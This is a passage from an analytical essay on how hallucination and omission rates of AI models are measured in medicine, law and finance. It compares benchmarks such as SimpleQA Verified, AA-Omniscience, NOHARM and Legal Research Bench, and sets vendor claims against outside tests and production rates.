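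Smaller models do much worse. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) tested 12 versions of four small open models, taken from different stages of training, and found that abstention depended on the wording of the prompt and hardly at all on the threshold. At a threshold of 75%, adding a line that told the model to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% should have increased abstention, but the rate fell by less than one percentage point.

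Moon also told the models how likely a given answer was to be correct, so they only had to compare that probability with the threshold. They still barely responded to the threshold, scoring 0.037 on a scale where 0 means ignoring it and 1 means following it exactly. An abstention rate alone is therefore poor evidence that a model can judge when to answer.

Other work finds partial compliance. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), Google's Gemma 27B gave its own confidence too little weight, so a 10-point rise in confidence offset only about a 6.6-point rise in the threshold. Training might help, but *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) describes earlier attempts to train one model for every threshold that failed. They may have failed because mixing many thresholds makes the training signal too noisy, or because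 a single model lacks the capacity.

A more basic objection is that a penalty can't give a model a reliable estimate of whether its answer is right. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026), which uses a rescaled version of the same rule, states this objection. A model that is 95% confident in a false statement about warfarin will still answer when the threshold is 90%, and the penalty applies only after it has answered.

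Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that real users rarely state a threshold, and that sorting replies into right, wrong and declined leaves no category for "I would guess". The rule also suits short questions better than long answers. A reply about a lease may contain 15 safe claims and one doubtful one, and it is usually best to flag the doubtful claim rather than decline the whole question.

### Two tests that count abstentions

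Researchers at Google cleaned up OpenAI's SimpleQA to make a test of 1,000 questions, which Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleQA Verified*, describe. Models answer from memory, and a grader marks each reply correct, incorrect or not attempted. A hedged reply that settles on a wrong answer counts as incorrect, while one that lists several candidates without choosing counts as not attempted. The main score, F1, is the harmonic mean of accuracy over all questions and accuracy over attempted ones, which works out as

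F1 = 2 × correct / (all questions + attempted questions)

Model A, which guesses, would have an F1 of 70%, compared with 62.5% for model B. In general, one more guess raises the expected F1 if its chance of being right is more than half the current F1. A model with an F1 of 56% can therefore expect to raise its score by guessing whenever it is more than 28% confident, which would be reckless for medical advice.

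These are some of the published results, in per cent. They date from September 2025, so the developers have since replaced these models.

| Model | Correct | Incorrect | Not attempted | Correct among attempted | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55.3 | 43.6 | 1.1 | 55.9 | 55.6 |
| GPT‑5 | 50.9 | 43.7 | 5.4 | 53.8 | 52.3 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 19.2 | 16.3 | 64.5 | 54.1 | 28.3 |
| GPT‑5 Mini | 17.3 | 23.1 | 59.6 | 42.8 | 24.6 |
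| o4‑mini | 23.0 | 73.5 | 3.5 | 23.8 | 23.4 |

Claude Opus 4 gave 63% fewer wrong answers than GPT‑5, but also 62% fewer right ones. When they answered, the two models were about equally reliable. In the last two rows, o4‑mini gave three times as many wrong answers as GPT‑5 Mini but had almost the same F1 score, which shows how lightly F1 penalizes errors. Haas and colleagues also report that models with search get nearly everything right, so the test doesn't show how ChatGPT performs when it searches the web.

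AA‑Omniscience, the test from Artificial Analysis, penalizes errors more heavily. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe its 6,000 questions, which cover 42 topics in six fields, including health, law and business. The models have no search and are told to answer only if they are confident. With c correct answers, p partially correct, i incorrect and a abstentions, the two main measures are

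Omniscience Index = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

The index deducts as much for a wrong answer as it gives for a right one, so it corresponds to a threshold of 50%. Models A and B both score 40 on it. Unlike a claim error rate, the hallucination rate leaves correct answers out of the denominator. A's rate is 100%, because it answered all 30 of the questions it didn't get right, and B's is 20%, because it answered only 10 of its 50. This 80% reduction is larger than either reduction in the first table.

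A model that gets 95 questions right and 5 wrong has an AA-Omniscience hallucination rate of 100%, even though only 5% of its answers are wrong.

When the test came out in November 2025, Claude 4.1 Opus had the highest index, at 4.8. It got 36% of the questions right, while GPT‑5 at high reasoning effort got 39% right but had a hallucination rate of 81%. Only three of the 36 models scored above zero, which is the score a model would get by declining every question.

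The hallucination rate's unusual denominator, the questions a model failed to get right, can mislead people. The website Live in the Future lists GPT‑5.5 with 57% accuracy and a hallucination rate of 86%, divides the second by the first, and concludes that the model gives about 1.5 false answers for every correct one. But the 86% applies only to the 43 questions in every 100 that the model failed to get right, so the model gives about 37 wrong answers per 100 questions, or 0.65 for every correct one. Similarly, the 54% hallucination rate that Artificial Analysis reported for GPT‑6.1 Sol in September 2026 would mean 27 wrong answers per 100 questions if the model's accuracy were 50%, but about 16 if it were 70%.

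### Shorter answers

A model can also make fewer errors by writing less. In the earlier example, where 2% of claims are false, cutting each answer from 20 claims to 10 lowers the answer error rate from 33% to 18%. Halving the claim error rate would lower it by the same amount.

On HealthBench, OpenAI's test of health conversations, the incentive is instead to write longer answers, because they have more chances to meet the grading criteria. OpenAI began to adjust for this in the May card for GPT‑5.5 Instant. It ran several models at different verbosity levels and estimated how much the score rises with length. It now subtracts 2.99 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000, and adds points at the same rate for answers shorter than that. On HealthBench Professional, the version for clinicians, the rate is 1.47 points.

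| | GPT‑5.2 Instant | GPT‑5.3 Instant | GPT‑5.5 Instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench, unadjusted | 51.5 | 47.9 | 50.9 |
| HealthBench, adjusted | 50.6 | 49.6 | 51.4 |
| Average length in characters | 2,145 | 1,724 | 1,922 |
| HealthBench Professional, unadjusted | 38.3 | 33.8 | 40.7 |
| HealthBench Professional, adjusted | 35.7 | 32.9 | 38.4 |
| Average length in characters | 2,872 | 2,285 | 2,775 |

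(OpenAI recalculated the older models' scores with an updated version of the test, so they differ from those in the March card.)

GPT‑5.5 Instant's average HealthBench answer was 78 characters under the limit, which adds about 0.5 points to its score of 50.9. The length adjustment reduces its lead over GPT‑5.3 Instant from 3.0 points to 1.8, so about 40% of the apparent gain came from writing more. On HealthBench Professional, the adjustment reduces the gain from 6.9 points to 5.5.

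Shorter answers may explain part of the 26.8% reduction in hallucinations announced in March, depending on what OpenAI counted. GPT‑5.3 Instant's answers were about a fifth shorter than GPT‑5.2 Instant's on both health tests. If they were also a fifth shorter on the hallucination prompts, the number of false claims per answer would have fallen by about a fifth even with no gain in accuracy. Length is a less likely explanation for the 52.5% reduction announced in May, because GPT‑5.5 Instant wrote longer answers than its predecessor on both tests.

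The adjustment is rough because it removes only the average effect of length, so it treats padding and necessary warnings alike. Taken literally, it would give an empty answer almost 12 points on HealthBench. The hallucination section of the May card doesn't describe any adjustment for length.

### What an answer leaves out

Suppose someone who takes warfarin asks how to use ibuprofen for back pain. The model replies that ibuprofen reduces inflammation, that a common dose is 400 mg up to three times a day, and that taking it with food may help prevent an upset stomach. A grader who checks each claim will probably pass all three. But the reply omits the risk of serious bleeding, so following it could harm the person.

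*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that counts such omissions. It uses 100 cases across ten specialties, based on real questions that Stanford doctors sent to specialists, plus ten reworded variants of each case. For each case, the researchers listed actions a doctor might plausibly take, such as ordering a test, starting a drug or arranging a follow-up, for a total of 4,249. Three doctors rated each action from 1 to 9. Leaving out an action rated 7 or higher counts as an error of omission, and recommending one rated 3 or lower counts as an error of commission. An error counts as severe only if all three doctors gave the action the most extreme rating.

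The main analysis covered 20 language models and four AI tools designed for clinicians. Their advice could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the model. Omissions made up more than 80% of the severe errors, so a check for false statements would miss most of them.

Wu and colleagues also calculated what would happen if a doctor did nothing, and found a potential for severe harm in 37% of cases, a higher rate than for any model they tested. A model that declined every medical question would have a hallucination rate of zero, but on these cases it would be more dangerous than any of the tested models.

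The results depend partly on a strict grader, which often counted an action as missing when the answer only implied it. Many omissions concerned counselling and follow-up, which a doctor reading the advice might add anyway. The percentages measure potential harm in selected cases, not injuries to patients. But the automatic grader agreed with doctors about as well as they agreed with each other (a kappa of 0.80 against 0.78). A penalty for long answers also hardly changed the ranking of the models, so the best models didn't score well just by listing everything.

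People who use AI models also leave things out. In a randomized trial with 101 doctors, those who could consult GPT‑5.4 wrote better plans than those who had only conventional resources. But they often left out appropriate recommendations that GPT‑5.4 had given them, and they still scored lower than many of the AI systems did alone.

An average score can also hide a model's omissions on particular subjects, where users would get much less help than the average suggests. *IatroBench* (2026) scores the harm from omissions in medical scenarios on a scale of 0 to 4. In one scenario about reducing the harm from risky behaviour, GPT‑5.2 averaged 3.2, while Claude Opus scored 0 and Gemini 0.2. But GPT‑5.2 wasn't uniformly cautious, as it scored 0 on several of the benchmark's "Golden Hour" scenarios.

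### Telling caution from knowledge

The table shows three hypothetical successors to the same model, and each answered the same 100 medical questions. "Missing warnings" are warnings that experts had listed in advance as essential but that the model left out.

| | Old model | Knows more | Declines more | Writes less |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions declined | 0 | 0 | 30 | 0 |
| True claims | 1,920 | 1,960 | 1,360 | 960 |
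| False claims | 80 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Claim error rate | 4% | 2% | 2.9% | 4% |
| Missing warnings | 20 | 10 | 40 | 45 |

A company could announce "50% fewer hallucinated claims" for any of the three models. Readers can use the claim error rate to identify the model that merely writes less, but the one that declines more still looks like an improvement. To tell them apart, readers need every row of the table for both the old and new models. OpenAI's May card describes two error rates for its hallucination tests but doesn't mention an abstention rate, the number of claims per answer or a count of omissions.

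For short questions, the numbers of right, wrong and declined answers are enough to calculate all the rates in this section except those that give partial credit. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) recommends publishing abstention rates next to accuracy, broken down by type of problem. Its example is two models that are both 85% accurate, one declining 5% of questions and the other 40%. If the 85% refers to attempted questions, the first model gives about 81 right answers per 100 questions and the second gives 51.

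Even these counts don't measure how many questions a model can answer correctly, because it may abstain on some that it would have got right. The simplest remedy is to rerun the test and require both models to answer every question. If model B then gets 70 of the 100 right, it can answer as many as A and only abstains more often. If it gets 80, it can answer more than A, and 30 of its 40 abstentions were on questions it could get right.

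## What outside tests find in medicine, law and finance

Every percentage that OpenAI announced for these domains in 2026 comes from its own tests. No outside tester seems to have repeated the comparison behind the 52.5% drop by running GPT‑5.3 Instant and GPT‑5.5 Instant on the same questions. Outside researchers test AI models in all three domains, but mostly test other models and count other kinds of error.

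### Recent medical tests

Researchers at Mount Sinai, a New York hospital system, measure how often a model accepts a falsehood that the user supplies. They write patient descriptions and plant one invented detail in each, such as a lab test, physical sign or disease that doesn't exist. An answer fails if it repeats the detail or builds on it. In the group's 2026 paper, GPT‑5 failed on 65% of cases and the older GPT‑4o on 53%, according to a summary by Respan, a software vendor.

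If both models answered 300 cases, as in the group's original study, the margin of error on that 12-point gap is about 8 points, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. But GPT‑5 came out in August 2025, and OpenAI has released several newer models since.

In the original 2025 study, Omar and colleagues ran 300 cases through six models, which failed 65.9% of the time on average. Adding a one-line instruction to prevent these failures cut the same models' rate by a third, to 44.2%, so a product's hidden instructions could affect the failure rate as much as a model upgrade. Making the models' output less random didn't help.

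Few real questions contain an invented disease. If one referral letter in 100 had an error like this and the model accepted it 65% of the time, the error would affect 0.65% of its answers. The test is useful for comparing how models treat a false detail, but it doesn't measure how often patients get a wrong answer.

*A Multiagent Large Language Model Framework for Emergency Treatment Recommendation* (2026) covers advice on treating strokes. A single model had a mean hallucination rate of 33.6%, compared with 20.6% for a system in which several model agents worked on each case. The omission rate was 38.5% for the single model and 24.5% for the multi-agent system. Omissions were more common than hallucinations in both set-ups, and also among the severe errors in the Stanford NOHARM test.

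Many medical studies don't count hallucinations. *Generative large language models in the clinical management of Alzheimer's disease*, a 2026 review, found that only 2 of 11 studies counted them. In one, GPT‑4 invented 3 scores on a common memory test and the open model LLaMA‑2 invented 27. The other found no fabricated answers to 60 questions from caregivers. Zero in 60 is consistent with a true rate of up to about 5%, by the rule of three. None of the 11 studies followed a model's use in actual care.

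### Errors in clinical notes

Some hospitals and clinics use software that listens to a consultation and drafts the doctor's note. In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) had clinicians check 12,999 sentences from 450 such notes against the consultation transcripts. The models were of the GPT‑4 generation, so the results are out of date, but the method is still a good example of careful counting.

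The clinicians found 191 sentences that the transcript didn't support, a hallucination rate of 1.47%. They judged 84 of these (44%) to be major, meaning they could affect diagnosis or treatment if left uncorrected.

The clinicians also looked for parts of the consultation that were missing from the notes. Of 49,590 sentences in the transcripts, the notes left out 1,712 (3.45%) that they should have covered. The clinicians judged 286 of these omissions (17%) to be major.

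The two rates have different denominators, so they are easier to compare per note. On average, there was about one major hallucination in every five notes and nearly two major omissions in every three notes. A doctor who only checked that each sentence in the draft was true would miss the omissions, which made up most of the major errors.

These averages cover 18 combinations of prompts and workflows, so they understate how well the best ones did. Asgari and colleagues report that their refinements brought major errors below the rates that earlier studies had found in notes written by people. That is encouraging, but the earlier studies examined different notes, and their reviewers may have used a different standard for a major error. Most of the team worked at Tortus AI, a London company that sells this kind of software, so the study isn't fully independent.

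### Why the medical rates differ so much

*MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a 2026 checklist for studies of medical summaries, reports that published hallucination rates range from 1.47% to 61.6%. The lowest figure comes from Asgari and colleagues. Differences in what researchers count can produce much of this range, even if the models are equally good.

Counting hallucinations per note instead of per sentence is enough to change the rate greatly. A note in the Asgari study had about 29 sentences. If errors were independent, a rate of 1.47% per sentence would mean that about 35% of notes contained at least one hallucination.

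Tests also differ in how often they include false details planted to make a model fail. Asgari and colleagues asked for summaries of consultation transcripts with no planted details, while Omar and colleagues planted one in every case. A hypothetical model might accept 60% of planted details but add a false statement to 2% of its answers when nothing is planted. Its measured error rate would be about 60% if every case had a planted detail and about 8% if a tenth of cases did.

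The standard of truth matters too. Checking a note against a transcript is easier than judging treatment advice, on which doctors may disagree.

Finally, a study may count every error or only dangerous ones. Major hallucinations made up about 0.65% of the sentences in the Asgari study, less than half of the overall hallucination rate. The NOHARM test counts only potentially severe harm, but it includes harm from omissions.

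*MEDAI-LLM-SUMM* cites an earlier review of 30 studies of medical summaries. Only two of those studies tested a model on data from an outside institution or population, and only one analysed the risk to patients.

### Legal research in 2026

Law has more recent outside data. Vals AI, a company that runs its own tests of AI models on professional tasks, gives results for 91 models on its *Legal Research Bench* as of 5 November 2026. Practising lawyers wrote the test's 208 private questions about American law and a list of requirements for each, with about nine requirements per list on average. Vals grades each answer as a whole, and an answer passes only if it meets every requirement. According to the paper of the same name (Drozdov, Chen and colleagues, 2026), every legal authority the answer cites must also pass a check.

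One of the public sample questions concerns a Virginia company that leases two refrigerated trailers. The compressors fail, the manufacturer goes bankrupt, and the company stops paying the firm that financed the lease. The model must decide whether the company may stop paying and whether the finance firm is responsible for the defects. Vals's sample answer is no to both. The model can search the web and a database of court decisions, and it has up to three hours.

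The table shows the leading model, one of the three that tied for second place, and some of OpenAI's.

| Model | Answers that passed, of 208 | Pass rate | Average time per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 116 | 55.8% | 52 minutes |
| Claude Opus 5 | 115 | 55.3% | 31 minutes |
| GPT‑5.6 Sol | 100 | 48.1% | 77 minutes |
| GPT‑5.5 | 84 | 40.4% | 38 minutes |
| GPT‑6 Astra | 82 | 39.4% | 25 minutes |
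| GPT‑6.1 Sol | 80 | 38.5% | 34 minutes |
| GPT‑5.6 Luna | 76 | 36.5% | 40 minutes |
| GPT‑6 Sol | 60 | 28.8% | 24 minutes |

With 208 questions, the margin of error on the difference between two models near the top of the ranking is about 9.5 points if one treats their results as separate samples. By that standard, Gemini 4 Carbon isn't clearly better than any of the next 16 models. Comparing the models question by question would narrow the margin, but that requires each model's result on each question.

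The pass rate also can't be converted into a hallucination rate. The best model failed 44% of questions, but an answer can fail for leaving out an exception to a rule, even if everything in it is true. Because an answer must meet every requirement to pass, small failure rates also add up. A model that met each requirement 94% of the time would pass only 57% of questions with nine requirements, if its failures were independent. Vals defends the strict rule by arguing that a partly correct legal answer can be more dangerous than a wrong one, because it may seem sound. That seems right for a lawyer who will rely on the answer.

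GPT‑5.4 grades the answers. Vals chose it because it agreed with the majority of three expert reviewers 87.4% of the time, compared with an average of 83.4% for individual reviewers. But if the 87.4% refers to single requirements, the grader would match the experts on all nine only about 30% of the time, again assuming independence. Many of those mismatches wouldn't change the overall result, since an answer that misses several requirements fails anyway. An answer that meets all nine requirements is more likely to get the wrong result, because one wrong verdict is enough to fail it.

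Pass rates varied widely between areas of law. Across all models, the pass rate was 48.8% in health law and 15.9% in family law. GPT‑5.6 Sol passed 24 of 30 health law questions but only 3 of 22 family law questions, so someone with a custody dispute would learn little from its overall score. The samples are small, but a gap that wide is unlikely to be due to chance. All the models also did worse when they had to reconcile conflicting authorities.

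The same models score much higher on other legal tests. Claude Fable 5.1 got 88.5% on Vals AI's *LegalBench*, a collection of open-source legal reasoning tasks, and 75.4% on Vals AI's *Immigration Bench*, which has 262 questions. It got 55.3% on Legal Research Bench, where it passed only 4 of the 11 immigration questions. A company could use any of these figures to describe how well the model handles law.

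Most people who ask a chatbot about the law aren't doing professional research. In November, Vals and NextLadder Ventures, a philanthropic fund, reported on 23 models they had tested on everyday civil problems. The models explained the law better than they directed people to local help. They met only 30% to 50% of the criteria for local referrals, according to EconoTimes' *AI Legal Benchmark Finds Local Referrals Lag Behind Legal Explanations* (2026). A tenant who gets an accurate account of eviction law but no usable phone number may still miss the hearing, even though the chatbot said nothing false.

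An older Vals report, from October 2025, was more favorable to the AI tools. It compared ChatGPT and three legal products with lawyers on 200 research questions, and the AI tools were more accurate than the lawyers (Legal Tech Monitor, 2025). Law firms and academics graded the answers without knowing who had written them. Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI's benchmarking report for legal research is out* noted that the market leaders were missing from the comparison.

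### Legal tools sold as free of hallucination

An earlier test included the market leaders, which had not volunteered for it. In 2023 LexisNexis promised "hallucination-free" legal citations, and Thomson Reuters said that its approach avoided hallucinations. Both companies sell tools that search a legal database and then have a language model write an answer from the results. Magesh, Surani and colleagues tested these claims on about 200 questions in *Hallucination-Free?* (2025). They published their plan in advance, so they couldn't choose a favourable analysis afterwards. The tools they tested date from 2024, so the results shouldn't be used to judge what the companies sell now.

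The study judges separately whether an answer is right and whether its sources support it.

| Answer | Sources | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Support the answer | Accurate |
| Right | Missing | Incomplete |
| Right | Real, but don't support the answer | Hallucinated |
| Wrong | Any | Hallucinated |
| Tool declines | None | Incomplete |

The third row matters most. Suppose a lawyer asks how long a client has to appeal, and the tool correctly answers 30 days but cites a real case about something else. A grader who checks only facts would pass this answer. Magesh and colleagues count it as a hallucination because a lawyer who puts that citation in a brief will mislead the court.

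A real source can also support an answer that is no longer correct. When asked which constitutional standard applies to abortion restrictions, Lexis+ AI gave the "undue burden" test from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, which the Supreme Court had overruled in 2022. Software that only checks whether a cited case exists would miss this error.

Lexis+ AI hallucinated on 17% of the questions and Westlaw's AI‑Assisted Research, from Thomson Reuters, on 33%. GPT‑4, without a legal database, hallucinated on 43%. Ask Practical Law AI, another Thomson Reuters product, hallucinated about as often as Lexis+ AI but was much less useful, because it gave incomplete answers more than 60% of the time.

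These rates may be higher than a typical user would see, because some questions contained false premises or asked about recent changes in the law. The test used only about 200 questions, so the margin of error is around 5 percentage points for Lexis+ AI and 6.5 for Westlaw.

Both companies disputed the results. LexisNexis said its own analysis showed a much lower rate, and that its promise covered only the linked citations, not the whole answer. This is a narrow promise, since a link can lead to a real case that doesn't support the sentence before it. Thomson Reuters objected that the first version of the study had put general legal questions to Ask Practical Law AI, which draws on the company's practice guides. The researchers had wanted to test Westlaw's tool but couldn't get access. Thomson Reuters then gave them access, and Westlaw's tool did worse than Ask Practical Law AI. The company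 said its own tests showed about 90% accuracy.

Part of this dispute is about definitions. Stanford HAI, the university institute where some of the researchers work, pointed out that the companies had not published hard evidence or precisely defined "hallucination". A tool could be right 90% of the time on a company's chosen questions and still hallucinate on 33% of a harder set, especially if the company didn't check whether each source supported the answer.

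### Court cases with invented citations

Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, keeps a public database of court decisions that deal with AI hallucinations in legal filings. *Mata v. Avianca* was an early example. By the end of 2025 the database listed several hundred cases from around the world, many of them involving people who had no lawyer.

The database shows that invented citations keep reaching courts and is a good source of examples. But it can't give an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings people write with AI. It also includes a case only if someone spots the false citation, the court mentions it in a decision and Charlotin learns of the decision.

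These steps can make the count rise while models improve, as in this invented example:

| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Filings written with AI | 50,000 | 300,000 |
| Share with an invented citation | 1% | 0.5% |
| Filings with an invented citation | 500 | 1,500 |
| Share that reach the database | 20% | 40% |
| Cases in the database | 100 | 600 |

The error rate halved, but the number of recorded cases grew sixfold because more people used AI and judges got better at catching mistakes. Conversely, if lawyers started checking every citation, the number of cases would fall even if the models produced as many fake citations as before.

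The count is also biased towards invented cases, which are the easiest errors to prove. The database probably misses most citations of real cases that don't support the argument they are cited for.

### Financial questions

There is less outside evidence in finance than in medicine or law. The main recent study of financial advice for ordinary people is another test by Vals AI and NextLadder. NextLadder Ventures' *Leading AI Models Still Missing Critical Details When Giving Financial Advice* (2026) announced the results on 13 November. As the title suggests, its main criticism is that models leave out important details, so the study doesn't test whether they now make fewer false financial claims.

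OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Financial Services* (2026) calls GPT‑6 Astra state of the art at finding information and at financial reasoning, but gives no error rate. The product lets bankers trace a figure back to the table or passage it came from. That should make errors easier to catch, though a correct link doesn't guarantee that the model chose the right row or did the right calculation.

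Most financial tests ask about company filings, and they usually count the final answer as one unit. Suppose a company reports these figures, in millions of dollars:

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 3,900 | 4,210 |
| Operating profit | 429 | 505 |

An analyst asks for revenue in 2025, the operating margin in 2025 (operating profit as a share of revenue) and the growth in operating profit. The correct answers are $4.21 billion, 12.0% and 17.7%. A model can go wrong in several ways even if it copies every number accurately:

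| Error | Model's answer | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong unit | Revenue was $4.21 million | The model read millions as thousands |
| Wrong year | The margin was 11.0% | The model used the 2024 column |
| Wrong calculation | Profit grew by 15.0% | The model divided the increase by the 2025 figure |

A grader that searches for each number separately could miss the second error, because 11.0% is a true figure for this company. The grader also has to check the year. The third error is even harder to find by searching, since no filing contains the wrong result and many don't state the right one either. The grader has to repeat the calculation to find it.

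The best-known test of this kind is FinanceBench, which Pranab Islam and colleagues published in 2023. It contains 10,231 questions about public companies, and the researchers checked models' answers to 150 of them by hand. GPT‑4 Turbo, then one of the best models, failed on 81% of those 150 when it had to find the information in a shared database of filings.

GPT‑4 Turbo gave a wrong answer to only 13% of the questions and no answer to another 68%, so the 81% isn't a hallucination rate either. When given the right pages, it answered 85% correctly, so most of its failures came from searching, not from reading or arithmetic. Models have changed so much since 2023 that none of these figures describes a current product.

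In 2025 Vals AI and finance professionals wrote 537 questions for a harder test, Vals AI's Finance Agent benchmark, in which models search filings and carry out an analyst's research tasks. OpenAI's o3 scored highest when the benchmark launched, with 46.8%. Like the pass rate in Legal Research Bench, this score does not separate false statements from other failures.

Questions about company filings, such as what a firm's operating margin was, also cover only a narrow part of finance. When someone asks ChatGPT whether to pay off a credit card or add to a pension, the right answer depends on interest rates, tax rules and the person's circumstances. A test based on filings covers none of these.

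### How the domains compare

It isn't possible to rank the three domains by error rate from these tests, because the tests don't share a unit.

| Domain | Usual unit | What counts as a failure | Main weakness of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | A sentence in a note, or an answer about a patient | An unsupported sentence, an accepted falsehood or potential harm | Few counts of false claims by current models |
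| Law | A whole answer with its sources | A wrong answer, an unsupported citation or a missing element | Current scores mix false claims with omissions |
| Finance | The final answer to a question about a filing | A wrong number, and often a refusal | Few recent tests, mostly about company filings |

The error rates above for law and medicine are measured against different standards, so they don't show that law is far more dangerous. The best model fails 44% of legal research questions, but each answer has to meet about nine requirements. In clinical notes, 1.47% of sentences are hallucinated, and each sentence only has to match the transcript. A fair comparison would give the same model a similar number of questions in each domain, split all the answers into claims in the same way and have experts judge each claim.

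Omissions are a problem in all three domains. In the medical tests that count them, they outnumber false statements. Vals reports that legal answers often miss one or two required elements, and the financial advice test also suggests a problem with omissions.

### Whether outside tests confirm the announced reductions

None of the 91 models in Legal Research Bench is an Instant model, so the test can't confirm or refute OpenAI's 52.5% figure. The table shows the nearest outside comparisons to some of OpenAI's other claims. "Failures" are answers that accept a planted detail (medical test) or don't pass (legal test).

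| OpenAI's comparison | OpenAI's result | Nearest outside comparison | Outside result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT‑4o with gpt‑5‑main | 44% fewer answers with a major error | GPT‑4o with GPT‑5, planted medical details | 23% more failures |
| GPT‑5.5 Instant with GPT‑5.6 Sol | 68% fewer answers with an error | GPT‑5.5 with GPT‑5.6 Sol, legal research | 13% fewer failures |
| GPT‑5.6 Sol with GPT‑6 Astra | "Substantially fewer" errors on flagged conversations | GPT‑5.6 Sol with GPT‑6 Astra, legal research | 17% more failures |

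Two of the three outside results go in the opposite direction to OpenAI's, and the third is much smaller, so an announced reduction may not apply to every kind of medical or legal question. The outside tests measure different things from OpenAI's, so they don't show that its figures are wrong.

In the medical comparison, one kind of error can easily fall while the other rises. A model may make fewer false statements of its own because it has learned more facts, but also become more likely to accept the user's premises. The comparison may also involve different models, since OpenAI's figure is for gpt‑5‑main, the version of GPT‑5 that answers quickly, and Mount Sinai may have tested another version.

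The 13% and the 68% could both be correct even if they described the same models. Suppose the old model fails on 60 of 100 legal questions, 12 because of a false statement and 48 because of an omission. If the new model has 68% fewer failures from false statements and just as many from omissions, it fails on about 4 plus 48, or 52 questions, which is 13% fewer than 60. Vals doesn't publish this split, so the real proportions could be different.

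The models aren't the same, though. The GPT‑5.5 in Vals's test is presumably the longer-reasoning relative of GPT‑5.5 Instant, and it is a stronger baseline. Vals may also have used the July version of GPT‑5.6 Sol, while OpenAI's 68% is for the August version. And the difference is only 16 questions out of 208 (7.7 points), which is within the margin of error for unpaired results.

GPT‑6 Astra may have scored lower because it worked for less time. It used about a fifth as much text per question as GPT‑5.6 Sol and finished in a third of the time. OpenAI found that Astra's advantage on flagged conversations was greatest at very low reasoning settings, so the results may not conflict. The 8.7-point gap could also be partly due to chance.

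The outside evidence is more favourable to GPT‑6.1 Sol, the September upgrade for which OpenAI gave factuality its own heading. It had 14% fewer failures than GPT‑6 Sol in legal research, and Artificial Analysis found a lower hallucination rate on its test of factual knowledge. Both results match the direction of change OpenAI reported. But the older GPT‑5.6 Sol did clearly better than GPT‑6 Sol in legal research, with 40 more correct answers, so part of the upgrade may have reversed an earlier decline.

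The closest match between an OpenAI figure and an outside one is in their scores for GPT‑6 Astra. In September OpenAI launched Astra for Law, which gives GPT‑6 Astra a legal search index and special instructions. OpenAI tested it on 200 questions from Legal Research Bench that companies can license. *OpenAI launches Astra for Law, a GPT-6 configuration for legal research* (Riley, 2026) reports that Astra for Law got 54% right, while GPT‑6 Astra with web search alone got 38.7%. Vals scored GPT‑6 Astra at 39.4%, using different questions and tools.

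This suggests that OpenAI ran the ordinary model fairly. It doesn't confirm the 15-point gain from the legal version, because Vals's results of 5 November don't include that version. OpenAI could also see the 200 questions in advance, which makes it easier to tune a product to them, even unintentionally. OpenAI's *Astra for Law leads in legal intelligence* (2026), published later that month, calls an updated version a "top performer" on the Vals test but claims first place only on a different test.

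An outside group could check the 52.5% reduction without OpenAI's private prompts. It would need its own medical, legal and financial questions, answers from GPT‑5.3 Instant and GPT‑5.5 Instant under the same settings, and experts to check the grading of both models' answers. A much smaller reduction might result from the group's choice of questions, so it would have to include both hard and ordinary ones. The practical obstacle is getting the older model's answers, because OpenAI promised to keep GPT‑5.3 Instant in ChatGPT for only three months.

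## From test results to errors in real use

Neither OpenAI's tests nor the outside ones measure how often ChatGPT gives its users a false answer. This is the error's production prevalence, or how often it occurs in real conversations with a deployed product. Prevalence alone does not determine harm, because a false answer usually does harm only if someone believes it.

### Why a hard test doesn't give the real rate

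Prevalence depends on how often people ask each kind of question, as well as on how often the model gets it wrong. In this invented example, half of all conversations contain no facts to check:

| Kind of question | Share of answers | Error rate | Errors per 10,000 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard medical, legal or financial | 1% | 20% | 20 |
| Ordinary medical, legal or financial | 9% | 2% | 18 |
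| Other factual | 40% | 1% | 40 |
| No facts to check | 50% | 0% | 0 |
| All | 100% | 0.78% | 78 |

Suppose a new model halves the error rate on the hard questions and changes nothing else. The company can announce a 50% reduction on its hard test set, but errors in real use fall by 13%, from 78 to 68 per 10,000 answers.

OpenAI's data on failures other than hallucination suggest that no fixed factor converts failure rates on hard prompts into rates in real use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues compare results on the company's difficult prompts with rates in real ChatGPT conversations. On the difficult prompts, GPT‑5.4 produced disallowed sexual content 6.7% of the time and disallowed depictions of violence 16.9% of the time. In production, the rates were about 110 and 14 per 100,000 answers. The rates on the difficult prompts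 were therefore about 60 times the production rate for sexual content and about 1,200 times the production rate for violence. The ranking also changed, with violence more common on the difficult prompts but sexual content about eight times as common as violence in production.

Test results can even move in the opposite direction from errors in real use. From GPT‑5.2 to GPT‑5.4, failures on difficult prompts about violent wrongdoing rose from 2.1% to 2.9%, while the production rate fell from 25 to 16 per 100,000. Williams and colleagues found 13 cases in which a production rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between models, and the difficult prompts predicted the direction in seven. In three of the other six, neither model had failed on any of the prompts, so the test predicted no change. Hallucination tests may be more accurate, since factual errors are far more common than disallowed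 content, but I wouldn't assume so without a similar comparison.

### Random samples and user reports

The most direct way to estimate how often errors occur in real use is to check the answers in a random sample of real conversations. OpenAI came close in December 2025, when it tested GPT‑5.2 Thinking on prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations and found errors in 6.1% of answers written with search. That figure is much closer to an error rate in real use than any of the 2026 percentages, though OpenAI ran the model at its highest reasoning setting, which most people don't use.

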